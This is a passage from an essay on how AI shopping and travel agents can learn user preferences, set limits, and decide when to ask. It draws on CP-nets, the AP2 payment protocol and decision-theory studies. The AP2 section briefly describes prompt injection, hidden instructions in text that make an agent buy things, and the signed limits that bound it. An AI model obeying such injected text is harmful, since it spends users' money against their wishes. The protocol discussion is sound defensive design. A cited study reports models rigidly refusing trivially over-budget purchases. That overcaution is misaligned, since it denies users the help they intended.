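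The earlier example avoided this gap only because the preferred departure time depended on the number of stops. If the user had always preferred mornings, the agent couldn't have used the stated preferences to rank a nonstop evening flight against a one-stop morning flight. Simpler preferences can therefore leave an agent with more options it can't rank.

Brafman and colleagues fill some of these gaps with statements about importance, which can also be conditional. In one of their examples, the length of the journey matters more than the airline if the traveler is giving a talk the next day, and otherwise the airline matters more. They argue that people need such statements because budgets and other limits often rule out the favorite option. They imagine a man working late while his wife gets his evening clothes ready. He would like a black jacket and black pants, but the clean clothes that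 match are a black jacket with white pants or a white jacket with black pants. She can choose without calling him if she knows he cares more about the jacket.

However, if stops are "more important" than price in this sense, any nonstop flight beats any one-stop flight that is otherwise the same, even if the nonstop costs $5,000 and the one-stop costs $420. Brafman and colleagues recognize that this may be too strict when an attribute has more than two levels, since someone might accept a slightly worse airline, but not a much worse one, for a better departure time. Their conference example also leaves open whether stops or ticket class matters more on a KLM night flight.

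*Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) describes a way to convert statements like these into a numerical score, so that software can rank every flight in a database. But many ways of scoring flights would fit the user's statements, and some would favor flight A while others would favor flight B. To know whether a nonstop flight is worth $220 more, the agent needs a weight or a price from the user.

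Comparisons can also be hard to compute. To prove that one flight beats another, software looks for a chain of flights from the worse to the better, in which each step improves one attribute according to the user's statements. Boutilier and colleagues show that this is quick when each attribute has two values and at most one parent, with the time growing as the square of the number of attributes. In some more complex networks the problem is NP-complete, like many hard scheduling and routing problems. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014; first published 2008) that for CP-nets in general it is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still.

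This is unlikely to be a problem for someone booking a flight. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 possible flights, which a computer can search almost instantly. Fifty such attributes give more than a quadrillion combinations, so an agent arranging flights, hotels and meetings together could run into difficulty. But undecided comparisons are a more basic problem for delegation, because they appear with only two attributes.

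People's preferences can also form loops. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine when eating meat and meat when drinking red wine, and likewise for white wine and fish. Each choice depends on the other, but the preferences are consistent. Other loops are contradictory. Suppose our traveler keeps the two statements about departure times but replaces the general preference for nonstop flights with "one-stop if it's a morning flight, nonstop if it's an evening flight". Now nonstop morning beats nonstop evening, which beats one-stop evening, which beats one-stop morning, which beats nonstop morning. Each statement sounds reasonable, but whichever flight the agent picks, the user's statements favor a different one. Software can detect this contradiction during setup, while the user is still there to fix it.

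### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates that let other companies check a user's thresholds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each starts as "open", and the agent later adds a "closed" mandate for a specific order.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the AP2 guide to user journeys, a purchase in the user's absence works roughly like this:

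1. The agent works out what the user wants, repeats it back and drafts the open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface" displays the draft. This is a screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the signed mandates.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
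4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own digital key, which the open mandates name.
5. The merchant checks the order against the checkout limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment limits. Both must do this with fixed code, and either can reject the purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten types of limit, which it calls constraints:

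| What the user limits | Constraint types |
|---|---|
| Items and sellers | Line items, allowed merchants |
| Where the money goes and how | Allowed payees, allowed payment instruments, allowed payment initiation services |
| Amount | Amount range for one payment, total budget for repeated payments |
| Timing | Execution date, frequency of repeated payments |
| Link between the mandates | Reference from the payment mandate to its checkout mandate |

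AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It therefore treats every language model, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. If someone tricks the agent, the checks should keep the worst-case effects "strictly bounded". This is a strong case for hard limits, but limiting the damage doesn't ensure a good purchase. A signed maximum of $700 allows flight A, flight B and a $695 flight with three stops.

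Expiry dates limit the damage further. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and the samples in the documentation expire after one hour. Short expiry also protects users who change their minds, but it doesn't suit every task. An agent waiting for a fare to fall may need weeks, and one example in the documentation lets an agent make up to 12 monthly payments. For long-lasting mandates, the documentation advises giving users notifications and a way to manage them.

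In AP2, a constraint fails if the merchant doesn't recognize it or can't check it. The merchant can then return an error that leads the agent to ask for the user's approval. A merchant can also require confirmation when it isn't sure it can meet the request. These triggers depend on what the merchant can verify, not on whether the user would want a say. A user who wants to approve anything over $500 can get a similar result by signing a $500 maximum, because a more expensive purchase would then need new approval.

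AP2's ten constraint types don't cover travel time, the number of stops or conditions about the user's life. One AP2 example is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The amount range can enforce the $1,000 limit, but no constraint type measures distance from the stage. If the seats are already known, the user can approve a list of their product identifiers. Otherwise the agent has to judge what "close" means. "The shorter flight if I work the next day" also requires judgment, because the agent has to read and interpret the user's calendar. Developers can define new constraint types, but each one needs a fixed checking procedure that merchants or payment companies have adopted.

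A more fundamental gap comes earlier, when the agent decides what task the user wants done and drafts the limits for the user to sign. The specification places the details of this step outside its scope. Repeating the request back can reveal that the agent misheard, but it is less likely to reveal that the user forgot to mention long layovers, because the summary will leave them out too. The user's signature shows that they agreed to the limits, even if they chose them badly.

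### When no rule fits

Rules handle new combinations of familiar attributes fairly well. A $600 cap and an 18-hour limit both allow an 11-hour flight for $480, even if the user has never considered that combination. But the limits don't show whether that flight is better than flight A. Conditional preferences can rank some of the flights that pass, and weights can rank the rest. If no flight passes, the agent has to stop or ask, which is safer than picking the one that breaks the fewest rules.

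When an option has a new attribute, much depends on whether the rules list what the agent may do or what it may not do. The bullfight in Madrid was within budget and no rule prohibited it, so an agent that treats anything not prohibited as allowed would book it. A user who had approved only museums and walking tours would have avoided the bullfight, but would also have missed a flamenco show they might have loved. AP2's lists of merchants and items also allow only what is listed. Such lists suit payments, where an unwanted purchase is often worse than a missed one, but they would frustrate someone who delegated a free afternoon hoping for a surprise.

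Conditional preferences can handle changes that the user anticipates. A user who is asked what would make them stop wanting the cheapest flight might say "if sitting for a long time became painful". That condition would cover the knee operation, although the agent would still have to learn about the knee. For changes that nobody anticipates, an expiry date at least forces the user to review the rule.

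Rules can also conflict. Suppose a user has said "nonstop for work trips" and "never over $600", and the only nonstop flight is flight B. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, requires that the agent never violate a hard constraint and that constraints from the current session override long-term preferences. If the cap is hard and "nonstop" is only a preference, the agent buys flight A. If both are hard, it can't buy either. Giving priority to the current session also keeps the rules up to date, because a user who says "I can't sit for long this month" overrides an old preference for cheap flights. But an agent that reads email and web pages must be sure that the new instruction really came from the user. Under AP2, the user must approve any loosening of a signed limit, which is slower but much harder to fake.

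Exceptions are harder, because the user might want the agent to break a clear rule. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and various AI models scenarios in which following a rule could be a mistake. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% would buy it, while the models mostly refused. People also became stricter as the violation grew. Most (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models' refusals depended much less on the size of the violation.

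The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, which are now old, and the Fujifilm recommendation in *TurnFlow* shows a newer model making the opposite mistake. The experiment also doesn't show what the friend wanted. Participants said what they would do when running the errand, but nobody asked people who had set a $10 limit whether they would mind paying a cent more. Most surely wouldn't, but the answer is less obvious at $10.50. The best remedy in the study was to train models on people's explanations of their decisions. With as few as 50 examples, the models made more humanlike choices even in unrelated scenarios, but this training teaches a model how flexible people generally are, not how flexible a particular user is.

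*From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) tests a simpler remedy, a prompt that makes GPT-4o classify each rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline before acting. With the prompt, the model's decisions matched answers fixed in advance in 19 of 20 scenarios, up from 16. The test was small, and Khan wrote the scenarios, the answers and the prompt. In one scenario, a laptop cost $1,501.50 and the budget was $1,500. With the new prompt, the model classified the budget as soft and bought the laptop. That was probably right, but the model had to infer that the budget was flexible, which the person who set it could have stated in a few words.

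An agent can ask for that information when the user first gives the rule. The user might answer, "Spend up to $600 on your own, ask me about anything up to $700, and never go higher." Flight B now falls in the range where the agent should ask. But flight A is under $600, so an agent following the rule literally could buy it without mentioning flight B. The user needs to add that the agent should ask whenever a flight between $600 and $700 looks clearly better than the best one below $600. To judge "clearly better", the agent needs at least a rough idea of what an hour is worth to the user.

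## Choosing which question to ask and when to interrupt

An agent can store several possible values for an hour of the user's time instead of a single figure, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as the user answers questions. Take the user who valued an hour at $62.50 by one method and $25 by another, and suppose the agent treats the two values as equally likely. Flight B is $217.50 better than flight A at the higher value and $45 worse at the lower. B is better by $86.25 on average, so an agent that has to act now should buy it. The agent should ask first only if the answer might change the purchase and is worth the user's time.

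### Learning from one choice

People sometimes pick an option that isn't the best one for them, and the logistic choice model allows for this. It is a standard model of choices between pairs, and Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use it in a system that questions people about news articles. For the two flights, it gives

P(user picks B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

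Here d is how much better flight B is for this user, in dollars, and s is how erratic the user's choices are. If the flights are equally good, the user has a 50% chance of picking either one. If s is $100, the user picks a flight that is $100 better about 73% of the time.

Suppose the agent shows the user two sample flights, A and B, during setup, and the user picks A. To update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible preference by the chance that a user with that preference would pick A, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

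| Value of an hour | Probability before | Chance of picking A | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.50 | 0.611 | 0.305 | 0.86 |
| $62.50 | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.14 |

Flight A is now better by about $7 on average, so the agent should switch to it. If the user had picked flight B, the probability of $62.50 would have risen to 70%, and the agent would have kept its original plan.

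### Two ways to score a question

One way to choose a question is by expected information gain, how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely values give 1 bit, and probabilities of 86% and 14% give 0.59. Asking the user to choose between flights A and B should reduce the entropy by 0.22 bits, averaged over both possible picks.

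The other way is by value of information, which is how much better the decision should turn out if the user answers before the agent acts. If the answer revealed the value of an hour for certain, the agent would buy flight A when an hour is worth $25 and flight B when it is worth $62.50. On average, this is $108.75 better than always buying flight A. Buying flight B without asking is already $86.25 better on average, so the answer is worth the difference, $22.50. The answer helps only when an hour is worth $25, which is half the time, and then it saves $45.

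A noisy answer is worth much less. The choice between the sample flights is worth $2.64, because when the user picks flight A, there is still a 14% chance that flight B would have been much better. If the user were half as erratic, with s at $50, the same choice would be worth $14.61.

Suppose the agent replaces flight B in the question with an imaginary 10-hour flight for $726. Choosing it would mean paying about $44 for each hour saved, midway between the two possible values. Whichever flight the user picks, the agent ends up about 79% sure which value is right.

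| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A, or 10 hours for $640? | 0.22 bits | $2.64 |
| Flight A, or 10 hours for $726? | 0.25 bits | $0 |
| A perfect answer | 1 bit | $22.50 |

The $726 question is more informative, but it is worthless for this purchase. The agent should buy flight A only if it is at least 83% sure that an hour is worth $25, because wrongly buying flight A costs much more than wrongly buying flight B. At 79%, it would buy flight B whatever the user said.

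*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) shows that information gain is a special case of value of information in which the only reward is being certain about the user. That is the wrong reward for an agent that has to buy one of two flights. In the paper's tests, a version of the assistant that pursued information gain generally asked more questions for little or no benefit.

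For standing preferences, though, information gain has an advantage, because the agent doesn't yet know which flights it will have to choose between. If seven hours cost $306 on a later trip, the $726 question would be worth about $38 for that decision and the $640 question about $33. The best approach is probably to score questions against a sample of trips the user is likely to take. If the agent has no idea what those trips will be, it could use information gain instead.

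Both scores are usually calculated only one question ahead, so they can miss useful combinations. Asking the $726 question once is worth nothing, but asking two questions like it is worth about $9 if the user's mistakes on them are independent, because choosing the cheaper flight both times would make the agent 93% sure. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as a single sequential decision problem, which handles such cases in principle, but the calculation quickly becomes too large to do exactly.

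### How few questions can be enough

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) built a program that starts with the preferences of similar people, then repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and updates its probabilities. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current probabilities falls below a set level.

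They tried this on decisions about prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and women differ greatly in how they weigh that risk against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. They used preferences that researchers had already collected from 51 pregnant women, training the program on four-fifths of the women to learn typical preferences and testing it on the rest. With 108 possible outcomes, a full interview would have been exhausting. Depending on the mother's age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions under a loose stopping rule and 5.9 to 9.0 under a strict one. The longest interviews took 16 questions. On a scale where the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0, the average loss was at most 0.04 under the loose rule and 0.015 under the strict one.

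This is encouraging for a travel agent with data from many travelers, but the program had to prepare for only one kind of decision and knew all the possible outcomes in advance.

Chajewska and colleagues also prove that when a question has the form "Is this worth more than x?", the best x is always a point where two courses of action are equally good. For flights A and B, that is $31.43 an hour. People answer least reliably when x is close to their own point of indifference, but mistakes there do little harm. A user who values an hour at $33 and wrongly says it is worth less than $31.43 ends up with flight A and loses only $11. In the prenatal data, the program's questions were usually far from the woman's point of indifference anyway.

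### When to interrupt

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to ask. For each possible question, the agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of information. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question, and otherwise it acts. So if the user can say exactly what an hour is worth, the agent should interrupt about flights A and B only if the interruption costs the user less than $22.50.

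For someone whose time is worth $62.50 an hour, two minutes cost about $2. A perfect answer is worth much more than that, but the noisy choice, worth $2.64, barely justifies the question. Time is also not the only burden on the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better (2026)*, which gives agents a budget for interruptions, also penalizes questions that are hard to read or avoidable. Research reviewed in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right (2026)* suggests that timing matters too, because people need time to get back to what they were doing. Users who receive too many requests may also start approving them without reading.

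If we ignore these costs, an answer can't make the agent's decision worse on average. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and has the same options before and after asking. Such an agent can always do what it would have done without the answer. This guarantee can fail if the options change while the agent waits for a reply. If flight B's fare rose by $50 in the meantime, the user would pay the increase half the time. The average loss would be $25, which is more than the perfect answer was worth.

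Sometimes the agent should act first and let the user object. Suppose the user could cancel flight B without charge for a day, and that writing a reply costs the user $5 of effort. Asking first would always cost $5. Buying flight B and sending a confirmation would cost $2.50 on average, because the user would reply only if they preferred flight A. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant makes this comparison itself and asks less when corrections are easy. Flights A and B are actually both nonrefundable, so the agent should ask first if it can.

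The rule depends on the agent's probabilities being about right. An agent that is 95% sure an hour is worth $62.50 would value a perfect answer at only $2.25. If its confidence is misplaced, it will buy the wrong flight without asking, and the calculation won't reveal the error.

### One answer for twenty trips

Asking beforehand helps because one answer can guide many decisions. If the user will take 20 trips just like this one, a perfect answer is worth up to 20 × $22.50 = $450, which justifies a fairly long conversation during setup.

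Real trips differ, and many of them won't benefit. If a faster flight costs less than $25 for each hour it saves, the user should take it at either value, and if it costs more than $62.50 the user should refuse it at either value. If only 8 of the 20 trips resemble this one and the rest fall outside that range, the answer is worth $180. (A trip where seven hours cost about $306 would benefit more than this one, by up to $66.)

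Changes in the user's wishes reduce the value much faster. Suppose that between trips there is a 10% chance of a change that makes the two values equally likely again. If the user originally said $25, that answer is 95% reliable on the second trip and 86% on the fourth. By the fifth, it is just below the 83% that the agent needs to justify buying flight A. From then on, the agent should buy flight B, as if it had never asked. This reduces the answer's value over the 20 trips from $450 to about $53. Asking again every fourth trip would raise the total to about $266, for five short questions. For a user whose wishes change this often, brief check-ins are worth more than one thorough interview.

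### Minimax regret

All these figures depend on the agent's prior, the 50% probability it assigned to each value at the start. For a new user, that prior may be little more than a guess. Minimax regret is a way to choose without a prior. An option's regret is how much worse it is than the best option available, and the agent picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if an hour is worth $25 | Regret if an hour is worth $62.50 | Greatest regret |
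|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $0 | $217.50 | $217.50 |
| Flight B | $45 | $0 | $45 |

The agent buys flight B, as it did with equal probabilities. But it would also buy flight B given good evidence that an hour was 90% likely to be worth $25, even though flight A would then be $18.75 better on average. Critics therefore call the rule too cautious.

They also object that an irrelevant option can change the choice. Suppose a 24-hour flight for $50 appears. At $25 an hour it is by far the best option, which raises flight B's greatest regret to $240, while flight A's stays at $217.50 and the new flight's is $285. So adding a flight that the agent doesn't buy makes it switch from flight B to flight A. If it had assigned equal probabilities and compared average costs, it would have stayed with flight B.

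In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) acknowledge such objections but defend the rule for software that is unsure what its user wants. Good priors are hard to build, whereas upper and lower bounds are easier to get. The rule also lets an agent guarantee that flight B will be at most $45 worse for the user than the best choice, provided the user values an hour at between $25 and $62.50. Some buyers insist on such a guarantee and take little comfort in hearing that a choice was good on average.

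Regret can also guide which questions the agent asks. Wang and Boutilier had already compared ways to reduce regret with as few standard-gamble questions as possible. The 2006 work compares several more strategies, including one that always asks about the most uncertain number and one that asks only about numbers affecting the current best choice or its strongest alternative. If the agent is most uncertain about the value of refundability, the first strategy would ask about it, even though the answer wouldn't help choose between flights A and B, because neither is refundable.

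Boutilier and colleagues tested ways of choosing questions on a car rental problem with 150 unknown numbers describing the user's preferences. Questions aimed at the current choice reduced the greatest possible regret from 18% of the best car's value to under 2% after 80 questions. Asking about the most uncertain number did much worse because it used up questions on cars that didn't exist. But 80 questions are far too many for someone renting a car, and the users were simulated and always answered accurately. The study also didn't cover the effects of wording or the possibility that people form preferences as they answer.

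I would use probabilities when the agent has data from similar users, and check the greatest possible regret before any expensive purchase. If the two methods disagree, that is a good reason to ask the user.

### What isn't on the list

Both methods start from a fixed list of attributes and assign no value to a question about anything outside it. Suppose the agent in Madrid considers asking, "Is there anything you wouldn't want to watch?" Its model covers price, distance and time. No answer would change its probabilities for those attributes, so the calculated information gain and value of information are both zero, and the greatest regret doesn't change either.

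A user's answers can sometimes show that the system is missing an attribute the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) describes a program that suggests an option and asks the user to improve it. After each round, the program checks whether any set of weights on its current attributes fits all the improvements so far. If none does, it asks the user why the latest improvement is better and adds the reason as a new attribute. For example, someone who swaps Central Park for a museum might explain that they prefer to be indoors in winter.

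This method would have caught the contradiction when the traveler chose flight B in an ordinary seat but flight A with a bed. But one careless answer can create the same kind of contradiction and make the program ask for a reason that doesn't exist. Teso and colleagues report that this wasn't a problem in practice, though their users were simulated. The method also needs a contradiction to work with, and a user who has never had to choose anything involving animals won't have produced one.

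Users can also supply their own attributes. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani let someone say they want a "safe" car without defining the word. Their program asks whether particular cars count as safe, and learns only as much of the definition as it needs to make a good choice. If it learns that safety requires side airbags and no affordable car has them, it can stop asking what else safety requires. A traveler could do the same with "relaxing" or "good for children", but would have to think of the word first.

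Open questions can help reveal what a user cares about, especially if the user has something concrete to react to. People often discover their preferences while looking at real options, so "What would you change about this itinerary?" should work better than "What matters to you when you travel?" A language model can also suggest attributes to ask about. Handa and colleagues have a model list ten before the questions begin. The list then stays fixed, but they propose letting it grow when the user's answers don't fit.

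An agent can also account for the possibility that the user cares about something it hasn't listed. Suppose an outing of a kind the user has never discussed would be worth $40 to them, but there is a 10% chance that they would object for some unlisted reason and be as unhappy as if they had lost $300. Booking without asking is worth 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $300 = $6 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × $40 = $36, because the agent can drop the outing if the user objects. The question is therefore worth $30, or $3 if the chance of an objection is only 1%. Its value depends almost entirely on this probability, which the agent can't learn from this user's answers, although a company could estimate it from how often other users have objected to unfamiliar kinds of bookings.

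A simpler rule is to ask whenever a case looks unfamiliar. This is easy to automate for numbers, since a 30-hour journey is outside a range of 8 to 20 hours. For other attributes, whether a case looks unfamiliar depends on how the agent describes it. "Bullfight" matches nothing the user has approved, but the ticket seller may describe it as a traditional performance ten minutes from the hotel. If the agent uses that description, it won't ask, because the user has already approved two options that fit it.

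## Experiments on how wording, format and repetition change answers

A ticket seller who calls a bullfight "a traditional performance" can mislead a person as easily as an agent, but people's answers also change when nobody is hiding anything. In experiments, many people answered differently when a question was reworded without changing the facts, when they were asked for a price instead of a choice, and when they were asked the same question again a few days later. If an agent stores one of these answers as a standing preference, that preference partly reflects how the question was asked.

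### Two descriptions of the same facts

In the best-known demonstration (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% picked the certain program. Another 155 students chose between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The two programs were the same as before, but only 22% picked the certain one.

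The framing effect has been replicated, though it is smaller than it first appeared. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers, with nearly 30,000 participants, found that framing had a small to moderate average effect on risky choices, with big differences between experimental designs. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half the original size. For example, an effect of that size would result if 63% of people picked the certain program under one wording and 37% under the other. In that case, the choice would depend on the wording for at least a quarter of people.

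One objection is that the two versions don't mean quite the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Mandel argued that removing this ambiguity removes much of the effect. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted with precise wording.

FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists four studies that repeated work from the 1981 paper and records all four as successful. One of them, Many Labs 2, tested another of that paper's problems, about shopping, which is more useful to someone designing a shopping agent. A shopper is about to buy a jacket and a calculator when a salesman mentions that the calculator costs $5 less at a branch 20 minutes away. In 1981, 68% of people said they would make the trip if the calculator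 cost $15, and 29% if it cost $125. Many Labs 2 updated the items and prices and asked more than 7,000 people. The corresponding figures were 49% and 32%.

"The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that 68% of respondents would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% of a second group would do so when the calculator was $125. The saving and the drive are the same in both versions, so anyone who puts a fixed dollar value on their time should give the same answer to both. Similarly, a traveler who accepts seven extra hours to save $220 on a $640 ticket might refuse to do so on a $3,000 ticket. To find out, the agent can ask what an hour is worth at a typical fare and again at the highest fare it is likely to handle.

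The disease problem matters for questions about risk. An agent could tell the user that nine in ten passengers make a tight connection, or that one in ten misses it. Showing both descriptions takes little effort and at least keeps the developer from accidentally choosing the user's answer. Framing may still affect the answer, since the user can dwell on whichever description is more vivid.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

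In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic showed people pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. One pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4 or a one-third chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. People often chose the safer bet, then put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. In the main experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

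Economists were skeptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tightened the instructions and paid real money, on the theory that people had been careless because nothing was at stake. Reversals accompanied 56% of choices of the safer bet when the bets were hypothetical and 70% when they were real. According to Collins and James (2015), reversals survived Grether and Plott's variations, but Cox and Grether later reduced them. They used markets where people, unlike most travelers, made the same decisions repeatedly and saw the results.

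*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) provides the clearest evidence about what goes wrong. Loomes and Pogrebna used two methods to measure how much each bet was worth to the same 184 people. In one, people chose repeatedly between the bet and various sums of money, and the point where they switched gave the bet's value. In the other, they moved a slider to the sum they valued as much as the bet. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of buying or selling and scattered the slider questions among the choices to help people answer consistently.

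| | 25% chance of £50 | 80% chance of £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | £12.50 | £9.60 |
| Mean value implied by choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Mean value set on the slider | £18.32 | £8.87 |

In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people chose the safer 80% bet over the long shot in four out of five direct choices. When the bets' values were inferred from choices, only 13 people contradicted their own preference. When people set the values with a slider, 118 did, and 117 of them usually chose the safer bet but valued the long shot more highly. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, which is more than the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

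People who put a high value on this long shot using the slider also tended to put a high value on a similar one (rank correlation 0.915), so the slider answers weren't random. But the long shot's slider value was only weakly related to its value in choices (0.165). A questionnaire that checks for errors by repeating its slider question will therefore mostly get similar answers, even when they don't match people's choices.

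Unlike ordinary tickets, some things agents buy resemble long shots, such as standby seats and entries in an upgrade auction. Asking a user to name a price for a one-in-four chance of a lie-flat bed can lead to the same mistake. It is safer to offer the chance at several prices and see which the user accepts. Loomes and Pogrebna needed about 30 choices per bet for this, because they repeated each choice four times. An agent could get a rough figure from four or five choices by setting each price to split the remaining range.

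### Choosing and matching

Asking people to choose between options can also bias their answers. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012; first published 1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked people about two road safety programs. One would cut annual deaths from 600 to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took the program that saved more lives. Others answered a matching question, in which one cost was left blank and they filled in the amount that would make the two programs equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% thought saving 70 more lives was worth the extra $43 million.

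Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose between two options than when they match them, which means filling in a missing number to make the options equally attractive. They called this the prominence effect. When choosing, people look for a reason to pick one option, and "it saves more lives" is a good reason. Filling in a number makes them think about how much of one attribute they would trade for the other.

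The tradeoff a person states often disagrees with the choice they make later. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,217 Swedish adults about a cancer treatment that cost 1 million kronor per patient and killed 1% of those treated. The participants named a cost at which a treatment with no deaths would be equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the two treatments, with the safer one priced at the figure they had named. If that figure had made the treatments equally attractive, about half the participants should have picked each, but 90% picked the safer, more expensive one. In a second scenario, about spinal surgery, 94% did. Among specialists who set or study health priorities, the shares were only slightly lower, at 81% and 86%.

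That result is weaker evidence against matching than it looks. Someone who is exactly indifferent needs only a slight reason to choose one option, so the 90% could reflect a tiny error in the stated cost or a huge one. Persson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before people switched.

An agent can do the same for flights. Our traveler said that a 10-hour flight at $595 would be as good as flight A, which implies that they value an hour at $25. Suppose the agent then offers the 10-hour flight at $595, $650 and $700, and the traveler takes it at the first two fares but not the third. These choices imply that they value an hour at between about $33 and $40, so the agent should buy flight B at $640, although the matching answer favored flight A.

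Time was the prominent attribute for this traveler, but price may be for someone proud of never overpaying, in which case that person's choices would favor the cheap flight more than their matching answers would. So a developer can't fix the problem by applying the same correction to everyone's answers.

Matching can also produce unusable answers. In the cancer scenario, 46% of the Swedish adults named a cost for the safer treatment that was no higher than the cost of the riskier one, and Persson and colleagues excluded them. Most were probably protesting at being asked to put a price on a life. Few travelers will protest about layovers, but a user who misreads the blank could give the same kind of answer, so the agent needs to notice when someone prices a better flight below a worse one.

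Answers on rating scales also differ from answers in other formats. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favor the most important attribute more when they choose between options or judge how strongly they prefer one than when they do matching tasks or assign money values. Ratings fall in between. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), moral judgments also reversed completely from one task to another, even when the same people did both. A user could say in one format that animal welfare matters more than a cheap afternoon out, and imply the opposite in another.

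Which format an agent should trust depends on whether the aim is to match what the user would have chosen or what the user endorses on reflection. Choices are the natural evidence for the first aim, since they share the bias of the decision they predict. The second case is less clear. Persson and colleagues regard the choices as the mistake, because people who always buy safety ignore what else the money could do. But someone might equally say that they hadn't taken the 1% seriously until they had to choose it. Loomes and Pogrebna, who use choices as their baseline, decline to call either answer the "true" preference.

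### Ranges and lists

Swing weights depend on the user noticing how much each attribute can vary. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) asked people to weight the same attributes over wider and narrower ranges and found that they adjusted the weights too little. Fischer (1995) found that direct tradeoffs between attributes were most sensitive to the range, followed by swing weights and then plain ratings of importance.

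In the earlier swing-weighting example, the points for time should drop from 100 to 50 on a route where flights take 8 to 14 hours, while a $600 cut in the fare stays at 80. Suppose the user adjusts only halfway and says 75. The answers would then value an hour at $93.75 instead of $62.50, even though the user's preferences haven't changed. The agent would have no reason to suspect the new figure, because it asked again with the right range. One remedy is to ask about a fixed amount, such as one hour, whatever flights are available.

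Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave an objective more total weight when it was split into more parts. They asked people to weight three objectives, which they described with three, four, five or six attributes.

Suppose the form replaces travel time with "hours in the air" and "hours in airports", each with a six-hour range, and the user gives them 70 and 60 points. Each score is lower than the 100 that travel time got as a single item, but together they total 130, which raises the average value of an hour from $62.50 to $81.25. A developer who writes six questions about comfort and one about price can move users toward expensive flights in the same way without intending to, and a hotel chain that writes the form for its own booking agent would have a reason to skew it deliberately.

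The same applies to attributes suggested by a language model, as in the system that lists ten before it starts asking. If four of the ten are kinds of convenience, the list raises the weight users give to convenience. The agent can check for this by asking users to divide points among a few broad objectives, then divide each objective's points among its parts. If the totals differ from those given with the full list, the agent can test both with a choice between two complete flights, where splitting a label doesn't add a box to fill in.

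### The same question again

People don't always give the same answer, even when the wording and format stay the same. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One man always refused when the prize was small and always accepted when it was large, but for prizes in between he accepted anywhere from 7% to 93% of the time.

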